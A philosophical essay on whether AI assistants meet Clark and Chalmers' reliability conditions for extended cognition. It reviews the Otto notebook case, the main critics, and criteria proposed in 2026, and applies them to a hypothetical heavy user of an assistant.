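# Do AI assistants meet the reliability conditions for extended cognition?

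## The extended mind thesis and its tests for outside resources

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body, such as a notebook or a phone, can literally be parts of a person's cognitive processes or mental states. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in *The Extended Mind* (1998), using a man and his paper notebook as their main example. A new candidate is the AI assistant, which combines a large language model with an application that supplies instructions, tools and stored memory. Some people consult such an assistant about as steadily as that man consulted his notebook.

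Ruth, a hypothetical user, asks her AI assistant for help with almost every decision, including which train to catch, whether last night's rice is safe to eat, how to word a refusal to her sister, and what her landlord may deduct from her deposit. When a friend asks her such a question, she reaches for her phone instead of saying she doesn't know, and she seldom checks the answer. Ordinarily, we would say that Ruth has a very good tool. Philosophers who speak of embedded cognition develop this view, arguing that outside tools can help thinking, sometimes greatly, without being part of it. If the extended mind thesis holds for Ruth, her assistant is part of her mind, and a change to the assistant may be a change in her. Clark and Chalmers saw that this could have moral consequences, since tampering with a person's surroundings might then matter in the way that tampering with the person does.

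The choice between the two descriptions turns on a handful of tests, which Clark and Chalmers drew from the notebook case.

### Tetris and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling shapes to fit them into gaps below. They describe three players. The first turns the shape in imagination to see whether it will fit. The second can do that or press a button that makes the computer turn the shape on the screen. The third lives in the future and has a neural implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers take the implant's work to be cognitive processing. But the implant and the computer carry out the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the head. Anyone who counts the implant's work as cognitive but not the computer's therefore needs a reason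 other than location, because the dispute is about whether the mind ends at the skull.

The first two players do what real players do. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) found that a player can rotate a shape 90 degrees on screen in about 100 milliseconds, and they allowed another 200 for choosing the button. They estimated that imagining the same rotation takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, which Clark and Chalmers give as about 1,000. The estimate for imagined rotation is rough because it comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two displayed shapes matched, without playing the game.

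Players use the button for more than placing shapes. If they turned a shape only to place it, one with four possible orientations, arriving at random, should need one and a half turns on average. Kirsh and Maglio recorded more turns than that for every kind of shape, and players occasionally began within 100 milliseconds, before the whole shape had come into view. An early turn exposes the hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, a physical action whose main function is to make a mental task quicker, easier or less prone to error. They distinguish it from a pragmatic action, which brings the person closer to a physical goal.

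Clark and Chalmers draw from such cases what later writers call the parity principle, which holds that an outside process counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive in the head. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later defense of the thesis, treats the principle as a rule of thumb and adds a fourth player, a Martian born with the fast-rotation machinery, whose rotations everyone would call mental. Whoever applies the principle ignores where the process happens and otherwise judges the case as usual. The process need not work as neurons do. Clark concedes that the argument assumes people already have some grasp of what makes a process cognitive, and that at the crucial point readers must consult their own intuitions.

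A loop connects the player and the button. The player acts on the screen, the screen changes, and the change guides the next move. Clark and Chalmers call this a coupled system and note that removing the outside part lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would. They find the same loop in long multiplication on paper and in shuffling Scrabble tiles to find a word. The loop also separates their view from the older "externalism" of Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, which holds that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on the person's history and surroundings. Those can differ without any difference in behavior, but taking away the button immediately changes how a Tetris player plays.

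Clark and Chalmers require the coupling between a person and an outside resource to be reliable, but not perfect. This requirement, the origin of the reliability tests, answers the objection that coupled systems are too easily separated, since a pocket calculator comes and goes while the brain is always there. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with the objection, but they reply that the brain also loses capacities temporarily in sleep or drunkenness, and sometimes permanently after an injury. They consider a calculator or personal organizer reliably enough coupled if it is generally there when its owner needs it.

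### Inga, Otto and Twin Otto

A skeptic could accept everything so far and still hold that beliefs are in the head, since perhaps some processing extends into the world while mental states do not. Clark and Chalmers treat the extension of mental states as a further step that needs its own argument. Chalmers later explained in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* that they separated processing from mental states because it is not obvious that extending one extends the other.

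The argument for the further step concerns standing beliefs, which a person holds even while not thinking about them. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She already believed it was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking things up when he needs them. He too hears of the exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook entry and his wish to see the exhibition together explain where he goes, just as Inga's memory and her wish to see it explain where she goes.

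According to Clark, the most common reply is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street once he has read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He answers that we could describe Inga the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because Inga uses her memory without holding any view about it, and the extra belief would explain nothing. After long habit, Otto uses the notebook just as unthinkingly. This answer works well for Otto, but it has less force for someone who stops to consider whether a resource is worth consulting, because that person does have beliefs about the resource, and those beliefs partly explain what the person does.

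Twin Otto is a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inward, but some time ago he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street. Since the two men are alike inside, the difference in belief has to lie in their notebooks. The case also separates an entry's role in guiding action from its truth, which people tend to confuse when they call a resource "reliable". Twin Otto's entry is false, but it is still his belief because of the part it plays in guiding him.

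Clark and Chalmers consider several other differences between notebook and memory and judge them shallow. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't use her beliefs while she is asleep and still has them. Otto retrieves information slowly, but so does an imagined friend, Lucy, whose brain retrieves memories through a narrow channel, and Lucy still has beliefs. Otto has to look at a page, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed before its eyes, and nobody thinks this stops them from being memories.

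Chalmers has since restated the thesis to clarify what is contentious about it. Suppose a woman, Diva, loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage, and surgeons restore it with an external silicon circuit wired into her brain. Even well-known opponents of the thesis grant that her thinking would then extend into the circuit. They don't accept the same conclusion about Otto and his notebook, and Chalmers attributes the difference to the fact that Otto uses the notebook by looking and writing. His revised thesis is that outside things can partly constitute a person's cognitive processes and mental states because the person interacts with them through perception and action. He considers the view that perception and action mark the boundary of the mind to be by far the strongest objection. Ruth types and reads, or speaks and listens, so her case is also contested.

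The distinction between processes and beliefs also raises two separate questions about Ruth. When she works out a monthly budget with her assistant, proposing figures, reading the result and changing her mind, the nearest comparison is Tetris. The claim is then only that the exchange is part of her thinking while it lasts. For her question about the deposit, treating the assistant like Otto's notebook means claiming that Ruth already believes what it will tell her about her landlord's rights before she asks. That claim is much harder to accept, and an assistant could easily qualify as part of a thinking process without qualifying as a store of beliefs.

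### Four features and three conditions

Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's notebook that make the word "belief" fit so well there, rather than defining extended belief. They expected the word to fit less well as a case lost more of these features. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark gives three "rough-and-ready" conditions. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, calls these conditions the "trust and glue" criteria, now their common name.

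| | Clark and Chalmers: features of Otto's notebook | Clark: conditions on an outside resource |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and use | The notebook is a constant in Otto's life: when its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. | The resource is reliably available and the person typically invokes it. |
| Access | The information is directly available to Otto without difficulty. | The person can easily get at the information as and when required. |
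| Automatic endorsement | Otto automatically endorses the information when he retrieves it. | The person more or less automatically endorses the information, and does not usually subject it to critical scrutiny. |
| Past endorsement | Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did. | None. |

Clark and Chalmers call the fourth feature's status as a criterion arguable, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having consciously accepted them. They say the other three features certainly play a crucial role.

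Leaving out the fourth feature, past endorsement, makes the thesis more vulnerable to the objection of "cognitive bloat". Critics argue that if outside information can be belief, then everybody with an internet connection believes everything on Google. Chalmers answers that requiring endorsement on retrieval removes some of the bloat, that requiring past endorsement could remove more, and that he would accept whatever remained as a surprising but correct result. Past endorsement is the stricter requirement and the harder one for an AI assistant to meet, because the assistant composes sentences that its user has never seen.

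Clark's conditions also have a wider scope than the four features, which concern belief in particular. His apply to any non-biological candidate for inclusion in a person's cognitive system. To meet his standard for endorsement, the person should trust retrieved information about as much as something recalled clearly from biological memory. He contrasts this with other people's opinions, which usually do get critical scrutiny. Philosophers have since disputed whether these are the right conditions and how strictly to apply them.

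An outside resource can meet these tests to a greater or lesser degree. Clark and Chalmers give the example of a Filofax, a paper organizer. If its owner rarely acts on a relevant matter without opening it, it plays much the same role as Otto's notebook. If the owner sometimes says "I don't know" without looking, its contents count less clearly as beliefs. In intermediate cases, they add, there may be no fact of the matter, or the answer may depend on the standards used.

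A resource can also stop being part of someone's mind. Clark imagines that someone begins to interfere with Otto's notebook and that Otto notices and grows cautious. Once he feels compelled to check and double-check what he reads, the notebook is no longer properly part of his cognitive system. Clark seems to allow that mistaken suspicion would have the same effect, since he compares the case to that of a person who comes to believe that aliens are inserting thoughts into their head. The notebook's status therefore depends on Otto's attitude to it as well as on the notebook itself. Oddly, this means that if Ruth starts to verify her assistant's answers, as most people would advise, the assistant begins to lose its status as part of her mind.

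### Books, the internet, Google and other people

Clark says that a book in his home library does not count. He does not spell out why, but Clark and Chalmers had already said that they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he were consulting a book as a one-off. Smart quotes an earlier remark in which Clark makes the same point, saying that a theory would have little value if it implied that someone who bought the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and stored it in the garage knew all the facts in it.

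Clark and Chalmers wrote that the internet would probably fail on several counts, though certain files on a person's own computer might pass. They made an exception for someone unusually reliant on computers, adept with them and trusting. Such a person was an eccentric in 1998, but the description fits Ruth exactly.

By the time of *Memento's Revenge*, people could search the web from a phone. Clark says there that mobile access to Google fails the second condition, endorsement. He no longer gives availability or ease of access as the obstacle. He does not explain the failure further, but the likely reason is that a search returned a list of pages by strangers, and the user had to decide which to believe. An assistant returns a single worded answer, which does not require the reader to choose between sources. Whether users therefore accept it as they accept their own memories depends on them,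 so Clark's verdict on Google cannot settle it.

Clark and Chalmers have judged phones more favorably than Google. Chalmers repeats his colleague Ned Block's joke that the thesis was false when they wrote the paper in 1995 but became true when smartphones arrived. *Taking iPhone Seriously*, a paper on phones with satellite navigation, reports that Chalmers thinks his own iPhone meets the criteria and that Clark agrees, but the paper itself argues that the conditions clash with people's responsibilities for what they believe. The different verdicts on phones and Google can be consistent, since a phone holds numbers and appointments that its owner put there, much as Otto's notebook does, while a search engine finds pages the owner has never read. An assistant can do both, so a single verdict on assistants may be too coarse.

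The last case is other people. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's beliefs could not lie partly in another's head, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. They cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who could rarely remember names. His wife Nell rarely forgot one, and she recognized people for him in crowded hotel lobbies over 36 consecutive national championships. A waiter who knows a regular customer's favorite dishes might qualify on that one subject. Clark is more guarded, saying that other people typically do not count but in rare cases could. The allowance for single subjects matters for AI assistants because Ruth might trust hers without question on train times but argue with it about her sister.

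### What an AI assistant is

An AI assistant is built around a large language model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network to predict text. The parameters then stay fixed in any one model version, so a conversation with Ruth does not alter them. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one and averages about three-quarters of a word. The system picks one token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Information can affect the answer only if it is captured in the parameters or is in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. One OpenAI model from 2023 had a window of 4,096 tokens for input and output together, or about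 3,000 words. Current windows are far larger.

An application around the model selects the text that goes into the context window. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a small assistant they built that works this way. They split 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs and computed a list of numbers representing the meaning of each one. When a user types a question, the application computes the same kind of list for the question, finds the 20 paragraphs whose lists are closest to it, and sends the model a single text containing instructions, the 20 paragraphs and the question. The model then continues that text. Commercial assistants use variations of this method to supply web pages, uploaded files or notes from earlier conversations.

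The instructions alone can change an answer a great deal. Smart and colleagues asked the model "Who is Otto?" without giving it any of Clark's paragraphs. Under the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, the model described the Germanic origins of the name. When they told the same model, with the same parameters, to answer as Andy Clark, it correctly described the man with the notebook. They kept only one response for each version of the question, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, what Ruth gets from her assistant clearly depends on both the model and text that she mostly does not see.

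Smart and colleagues compare a language model to Otto and its store of paragraphs to his notebook. They doubt the parallel, partly because Otto decides for himself when to open his notebook, whereas in their system the application fetches the paragraphs before the model does anything. In the question about Ruth, she takes Otto's place, and the whole assistant, including both model and application, is the candidate for the notebook's. In Adjacent Possible's 2026 post *Notebooks And The Extended Mind*, a member of the team behind Google's NotebookLM connects the product's name with the thesis and with Otto, but this is only evidence of a designer's hope for the product.

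Otto's notebook was a single object that held its own contents. Smart points out that a connected phone relies on information stored elsewhere, so having the phone in one's pocket does not guarantee having the information. Most assistants' models also run on the provider's computers. It is not obvious whether Ruth is consulting the model version, the product named on her screen, or the conversation she has open. Chalmers favors something close to the last. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users interact with a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. If he is right, each new thread is like a new notebook for Ruth, unless the application carries something over from the old one.

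## What reliability means and how binding the conditions are

Whether Ruth loses anything in a new thread depends on which kinds of reliability an outside resource must have. "Reliable" can refer to three properties. Dependable access means that a person can get at the resource when it would be useful. Stability of content means that the same question brings the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. The third is a tendency to give true answers, which is usually what epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, mean when they call a source reliable.

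### Access, stability and truth

A resource can have any one of these properties without the other two. A man who carries a faulty calculator everywhere has dependable access to it, but it shows a different wrong total each time he adds up the same bill. A woman's notebook has stable content if its entry for a museum's address never changes, but the address is wrong and she usually leaves the notebook at home. A friend who knows the city well but seldom answers the phone might name a different restaurant each time someone asks for a good one near the museum. If all the restaurants are good, the friend's answers are true, but they are neither dependably available nor stable.

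When a question has only one correct answer, a highly accurate source is also a stable one. If the source is right 95 percent of the time, two consultations will both be right, and so agree, at least 90 percent of the time. But a stable source can still be inaccurate, because it may repeat the same mistake every time.

Clark and Chalmers clearly require access. They argue that if Otto often lacked his notebook when its information would be useful, the information could not guide his actions as beliefs do. Access also cannot be too difficult. They doubt that Lucy, their example of someone with slow memory, would count as believing the museum's address if she could recall it only after a hard struggle with mixed results, or with a psychotherapist's help.

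Their account of standing belief presupposes some stability, although stability is not on their list. Otto can believe the address before he looks it up only if it is already in the notebook. Strict stability would be too demanding, however, because human memory lacks it. The philosopher Terry Dartnall objected that a notebook is a static store of text while memory is active. Clark accepts this description of memory and agrees that mood, current goals and later information all affect what people recall. An experimenter can lead a witness to misremember the color of a car, but the same trick would not alter a written note. An assistant whose answers vary a little is therefore no worse in this respect than ordinary memory. But if it gave Ruth opposite answers on different days, it would be hard to say which of them she had believed all along.

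An entry does not have to be true to count as a belief. Twin Otto's false entry is still his belief, and even Gertler, who criticizes the thesis in *The Narrow Mind*, agrees that its defenders could not sensibly limit the mind to properly functioning systems. Otto would also struggle to show that his notebook was accurate, a puzzle Carter and Kallestrup discuss in the 2018 collection *Extended Epistemology*. He would be arguing in a circle if he relied on the notebook to show this, and his own memory is too poor to check it. So even a high error rate would not by itself exclude an assistant from Ruth's mind, although it would affect whether her beliefs count as knowledge.

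Trust differs from reliability because it is an attitude of the user, who can trust a bad source or distrust a good one. *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) uses "reliability" for access to information and "trust" for the user's attitude toward its truth.

### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

Heersmink reads Clark and Chalmers as stating necessary conditions, so that too little trust, reliability or accessibility rules out extension. Clark and Chalmers' own wording is looser. They allow that the word "belief" can fit a case better or worse, and they decline to give categorical answers about puzzle cases such as the villagers in *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, who forget the names of things and label everything. Clark also hedges his later conditions with words such as "typically" and "more-or-less".

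Their reason for requiring access suggests how to read the other conditions. In their view, information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding thought and action, and the conditions describe what a resource normally has to be like to play that role. Some access is therefore necessary, since information that nobody can reach can't guide anything, but this doesn't establish exactly how much. Meeting the conditions would be good evidence that a resource plays the role, but it isn't the same as playing it.

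The reliability requirement may be weaker for thinking processes than for standing beliefs. Clark and Chalmers imagine people plugging modules into their brains for extra short-term memory or for geometric reasoning. They hold that a module's work is cognitive while it is plugged in, even if it is not a permanent part of the person's equipment. They ask for reliable coupling when a resource is to count as part of the core of cognition, the basic set of abilities a person brings to any situation. An hour Ruth spends on the budget with her assistant could therefore count as extended thinking even if the assistant were unavailable the next day. A standing belief about her deposit, however, would have to last between consultations.

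Gertler argues that the conditions are also insufficient, using the example of an evil demon that controls the thoughts of a woman named Elsa. The demon never sleeps, so it is always available. Elsa can easily access the beliefs it supplies because they simply occur to her, and she cannot help accepting them. To cover past endorsement, Gertler adds that Elsa once mistook the demon for a virtuous creature and willingly handed over control. If the four conditions are sufficient, the demon is part of Elsa's mind. But when Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether a demon controls her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something outside her.

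The example fits the conditions less well than Gertler claims. Clark's first condition requires that a person typically invoke the resource, as Otto does when he consults his notebook, but Elsa never asks the demon anything. She also gave the demon a general permission, while Otto accepted each entry separately. But the first difference is easy to remove. If Elsa asked the demon questions and believed every answer, it would still not seem to be part of her, and her position would be much like that of a trusting user of an assistant that someone else controls.

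### Coupling and constitution

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two philosophers who oppose the extended mind thesis, object more generally that one thing can influence a process steadily and strongly without being part of it. Philosophers use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for inferring, without further argument, that something is part of a process (constitution) because it causally influences that process (coupling).

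Gertler notes that removing Otto's notebook would change what happens, but so would removing the sidewalk he walks on, and nobody counts the sidewalk as part of his mind. This is a problem for the argument that an outside device belongs to a cognitive system because performance drops without it, since the drop shows only that the person depends on the device.

Aizawa later applied the distinction to the trust-and-glue conditions in "Extended Cognition, Trust and Glue, and Knowledge", a chapter of *Extended Epistemology*. Some epistemologists had relied on these conditions to draw conclusions about knowledge from the extended mind thesis. Aizawa argues that the conditions do not give a plausible account of when cognitive processes extend. There is good reason to doubt that they could do so alone, because availability, ease of access and trust all describe a person's relation to a resource,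 and someone can have that relation to a station clock. If the clock is not part of the person's mind, something other than the relation has to explain why.

Clark argues that the notebook plays a role in Otto's wider information processing that would count as cognitive if it were played in the head. He does not claim that the notebook is a cognitive system by itself, any more than a single neuron is. On this account, coupling matters because it puts information where it can play that role. The sidewalk has no such role, because it supports Otto's weight but stores nothing that he reasons from. Clark avoids the fallacy this way, but he has to say which roles are cognitive, and his critics disagree with him about that.

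In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), Adams and Aizawa proposed that cognition must involve meaning that does not depend on convention. They argue that marks on paper have meaning because people follow conventions, whereas a person's thoughts have meaning without any convention. Clark doubts that the contrast is so clean, but he accepts it for the sake of argument and asks whether every part of a mental process must have non-conventional meaning. Someone who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets is thinking, although the meaning of the overlap is conventional. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later, and he takes that storage to be part of their minds. Adams and Aizawa themselves concede that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve non-conventional meaning. Clark's reply therefore removes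 a reason for excluding written words, including an assistant's, but gives no reason for including them.

Their second restriction concerns science. Human memory shows regular patterns. For example, people remember the first and last items of a list best, and they remember more when they group items into chunks. Adams and Aizawa doubt that similar regularities cover people using photo albums, notepads and address files, and they conclude that no single science could study inner and outer memory together. Clark answers that nobody can settle this in advance. Geology and chemistry use different terms and techniques, yet geochemistry exists. He adds that the processes inside the head may also be mixed, since the brain seems to handle conscious seeing and the unconscious visual guidance of movement in very different ways. These replies show only that a common science is possible, and Clark allows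 that the various mechanisms may have nothing in common except their role in informing conscious reflection and choice.

Another critic, Keith Butler, argues that the brain differs from outside resources in its control, because it always makes the final decision. Clark replies that the same test, applied inside the head, would limit the mind to whichever brain region decides, perhaps the frontal lobes, and exclude stored memories. If Clark is right, the fact that Ruth decides what to do with an answer does not show that the assistant is outside her mind.

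Robert Rupert's "Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition" (2004) develops embedded cognition, the view that thinking takes place within the organism, as an alternative to extended cognition. He argues partly that the embedded view is more economical, because it can account for the same achievements without changing what psychologists count as a cognitive process. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity when they object to mentioning the notebook in every explanation of what Otto does. They count the steps in everyday explanations of action, while Rupert counts the revisions to psychology, so both appeals can be sound. Both views allow that Ruth performs better with her assistant, so measuring an improvement cannot decide between them.

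Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, would not treat this as a yes-or-no question. They regard the embedded and extended views as guides to research. The embedded view directs attention to the environment, and the extended view to the tools people think with. Researchers then explain a particular phenomenon by describing the parts and operations responsible for it. An explanation of how Ruth arrives at her monthly budget might include the assistant as a part, while an explanation of how she remembers her sister's birthday might not. This gives researchers a practical way to decide what counts as a part, but it does not settle whether the parts belong to Ruth's mind or to a larger system that includes her.

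Clark favors a coarse standard for belief. A person should typically trust the information, and it should guide reasoning and choice in roughly the usual ways, closely enough that the person could live among others without constant misunderstandings. He concedes that information in public space probably never works quite like information in the brain, and that he has no further argument for readers whose intuitions differ.

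### Gertler's narrower mind

Gertler agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook has the same status as the standing beliefs in his brain, but excludes both from the mind. Gertler holds that a mind, strictly speaking, consists only of occurrent states, which are those active at the moment, such as a current sensation or thought. For Gertler, standing beliefs are mental only in a derivative sense, because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thought.

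One argument for this concerns explanation. The notebook sends Otto to 53rd Street only by causing him to think, at the relevant moment, that the museum is there. If Twin Otto misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street too. So the notebook makes no difference if we hold the occurrent belief fixed. But this argument risks excluding too much, because a cause can be relevant even when it works through a later cause. Otto's occurrent belief also makes no difference to his walking if we hold fixed the nerve signals to his legs, and Gertler does not want to exclude that belief.

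Gertler's argument from privileged access is harder to answer. In it, Otto shares a notebook with his twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the entries are beliefs, the brothers share the very same belief states, not just the same opinions, and neither has special access to them. Clark replies that exclusive access to one's memories may be just an accident of biology. If scientists found a way to tap into someone's memories, the memories would still be that person's. This reply makes shared beliefs conceivable, but accepting it means giving up a common assumption about what makes a mind one's own. Assistants would require a larger departure from that assumption, because a great many people can consult the same model version.

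Clark and Chalmers object that Gertler's view reduces the self to a bundle of passing states and threatens its continuity. Gertler replies that cars from one factory form a unified class because they share an origin, although the factory is not itself a car. Similarly, a lasting body could unify a person's passing thoughts without being part of the mind. If Gertler is right, no amount of reliability could make an assistant part of Ruth's mind. Her stored memories would be outside it too, so the view doesn't support the ordinary belief that memory is inside the mind and the phone is outside.

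### Degrees of integration and feedback loops

Some defenders of the thesis have stopped looking for likeness between inner and outer resources. They start from a complementarity principle, due to the philosopher John Sutton, which holds that outside resources can contribute to thinking by doing what brains do badly. A paper list keeps its items separate and unchanged, for example, whereas memories blend. Heersmink builds on this principle with eight dimensions, each a matter of degree:

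- **Information flow:** whether information passes one way, as from a map to its reader, or both ways, and how quickly.
- **Reliability:** how dependably the user can get at the information.
- **Durability:** how long the relationship lasts and how often the user returns to it.
- **Trust:** whether the user takes the information to be true, with or without consciously evaluating it.
- **Procedural transparency:** how little attention the user has to give to operating the resource.
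- **Informational transparency:** how easily the user can interpret what it provides.
- **Individualization:** how far the user has fitted the resource to personal needs.
- **Transformation:** how far use has changed the user's brain and skills, or the resource itself.

To describe durability, Heersmink draws on Wilson and Clark's *How to Situate Cognition*, which distinguishes one-off, repeated and permanent relationships between a person and a resource. Heersmink also distinguishes two-way from reciprocal exchanges of information. In a two-way exchange, a person writes an entry and later reads it back unchanged. In a reciprocal exchange, such as drafting an essay, each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the person and the resource are more closely integrated.

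A system is a clear case of extended cognition if it scores high on every dimension, and of embedded cognition if it scores low on every one. In the large area between, it may be unclear which a system is. Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions, although the philosopher Robert Clowes considers trust and transparency central, at least for outside memory. Without weights, the framework cannot settle whether a mixed case is extended or embedded, though it can describe the case in detail. Ruth's assistant is a mixed case. It may score high on transparency and durability, and on reciprocal flow while she works on the budget, but lower on individualization if it gives her much the same advice about deposits as it gives everyone else.

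Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, treats continuous interaction, in which a person and an artifact keep affecting each other, as both necessary and sufficient for cognitive extension. Such interaction produces non-linear relations, so the two contributions cannot be separated and added up. The account is meant to answer the coupling objection by specifying which causal relations make a single system. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, defends the related claim that continuous reciprocal causation is itself a form of constitution.

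Palermos accepts that this requirement may exclude shopping lists and directory services, because their users do not interact with them mutually. That limits cognitive bloat, but it also puts in doubt whether Otto's notebook qualifies. He writes in it and reads from it, but an entry does not respond to him while he looks it up. Looking up the landlord's rules is like using a directory, whereas the budget session has a real loop, since each of Ruth's messages affects the next reply, which in turn affects her next message. It is debatable whether the loop is continuous, because the assistant is idle between messages. Two friends planning a holiday also form a loop, so anyone who denies that their minds merge will want a further condition besides feedback.

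### Criteria proposed in 2026

Two papers from 2026 offer criteria written with AI in mind. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, argues that an AI system can change from a model of a person's thinking into a part of it, and requires three things together. The first is that the system and the user adapt to each other. The system must learn how this user makes decisions, and the user must come to depend on this particular system, so that removing it does more harm than switching between equivalent tools would. Zhao proposes a minimum of six months for this. The second is functional equivalence: the system's outputs must pass for the user's own, it must cope with new situations, and its internal representations must correspond in structure to the user's. The match can be imperfect. In Zhao's worked example, if people predict their own next-day scheduling decisions with 75 percent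 accuracy, the system must reach 69 percent.

Zhao's third criterion is causal coupling, which has a formal statement:

P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁)

Here H is the state of the human, A is the state of the AI system, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the system to state a′. The formula requires the intervention to change the probabilities of what the human does next. Zhao adds that the influence must be personal, reflecting what the system has learned about the individual.

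A sister who knows Ruth well would satisfy both the formula and the addition, so they do not by themselves answer the objection that coupling does not amount to constitution. To answer it, Zhao also assumes that every necessary component of a cognitive function shows in behavior at some point. Anyone who accepts this assumption must either name an observable difference between the coupled system and a genuine cognitive extension or give up the objection. Adams and Aizawa would reject the assumption because they hold that underlying causal processes determine what is cognitive.

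On Zhao's five-level scale, a notebook is at level 0, which covers storage only and counts as tool use. Personal AI assistants are at level 2, where Zhao says a system first becomes a component of the user's cognition. The scale does not fit Zhao's criteria well, because Zhao requires all three together but assigns functional equivalence only to levels 3 and 4. A level 2 assistant should therefore not yet qualify as a component. Functional equivalence is also a better fit for a scheduling program that predicts Ruth's choices than for an assistant that tells her things she never knew.

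*Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Clark and Chalmers. Its Augmented Cognition Framework, designed for setting educational goals, treats an AI system as a cognitive partner under four conditions. The system must be consistently available. The person must use its outputs in their reasoning without independently verifying all of them. Within suitable subjects, the person must accept the outputs as credible at first sight but remain free to override them. The person must also adapt to the system's abilities while directing what it produces.

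The third condition is more forgiving than Clark's. Ayodele and colleagues compare it to how people generally trust their own memory but occasionally check it, so a spot check would not disqualify Ruth's assistant. They say that the person and the system function as one cognitive unit once the four conditions hold, but they do not explain why this makes them a single unit rather than two that work closely together. Rupert could accept all four conditions and still call the result embedded cognition.

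The table applies the main proposals to Otto and to Ruth's two uses of her assistant.

| Criteria | Otto's notebook | Ruth looks up the rules on deposits | Ruth works out a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's three conditions | Part of his mind | Part of her mind if access is dependable and she accepts answers automatically | Doubtful if she questions each proposal |
| Rupert's embedded view | An outside aid | An outside aid | An outside aid |
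| Gertler's occurrent states | Outside, like his stored memories | Outside until she has the thought | Only her passing thoughts count |
| Heersmink's dimensions | Highly integrated | Mixed, with little individualization | More integrated, with reciprocal flow |
| Palermos's feedback | Doubtful, since entries do not respond | Probably outside, like a directory | Inside if the exchange is continuous enough |
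| Zhao's three criteria | Tool use | Tool use, unless the system has adapted to her and matches her own thinking | Level 2 on the scale, but short of the full criteria without functional equivalence |
| Ayodele and colleagues' four conditions | Not their subject | A partner if she usually accepts answers and directs the system | A partner, even if she sometimes overrides it |

Ruth's habits can change these verdicts. If she accepts each answer without comment, she comes closer to meeting Clark's conditions but has less of the exchange that Palermos requires. Arguing with every proposal strengthens the feedback loop, but she is then treating the assistant more like another person whose opinion she has to weigh.

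## Whether the same assistant is there when needed

Clark's first condition requires that the resource be reliably available and that the person routinely turn to it. Whatever Ruth's habits are, her assistant can contribute to her thinking only if she can reach it.

### Use, outages and limits

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Weekly use is not enough to meet Clark's condition, which concerns how often people consult the assistant when it would be relevant. An accountant who checks one formula with an assistant every morning and works out everything else alone uses it daily but doesn't rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook.

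Most assistants run on a provider's computers and stop working when those computers do. Suppose Ruth's assistant is available 99.5 percent of the time. Over 30 days, it is down for 3.6 hours. If outages come at random and she sleeps eight hours a night, she is awake for about 2.4 of those hours. If she asks 20 questions a day at random waking moments, about three of her 600 questions get no answer at the first attempt.

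Reliability depends on whether the assistant is available when needed, not on its total hours of availability. Over the same 30 days, Inga spends 240 hours asleep and unable to use her beliefs, far longer than the assistant's 3.6 hours of outages, but she seldom needs the museum's address while she is asleep. An outage can come while Ruth is standing on a station platform, wondering which train to take. For Clark and Chalmers, though, Otto keeps his beliefs even when it is too dark to read his notebook, because easy access in "most relevant situations" is enough. An assistant that answers 597 questions out of 600 meets that condition by any ordinary standard. A single 3.6-hour outage would be more disruptive than short breaks adding up to the same time over the month, but Otto could also leave his notebook on a bus for an afternoon without losing his beliefs.

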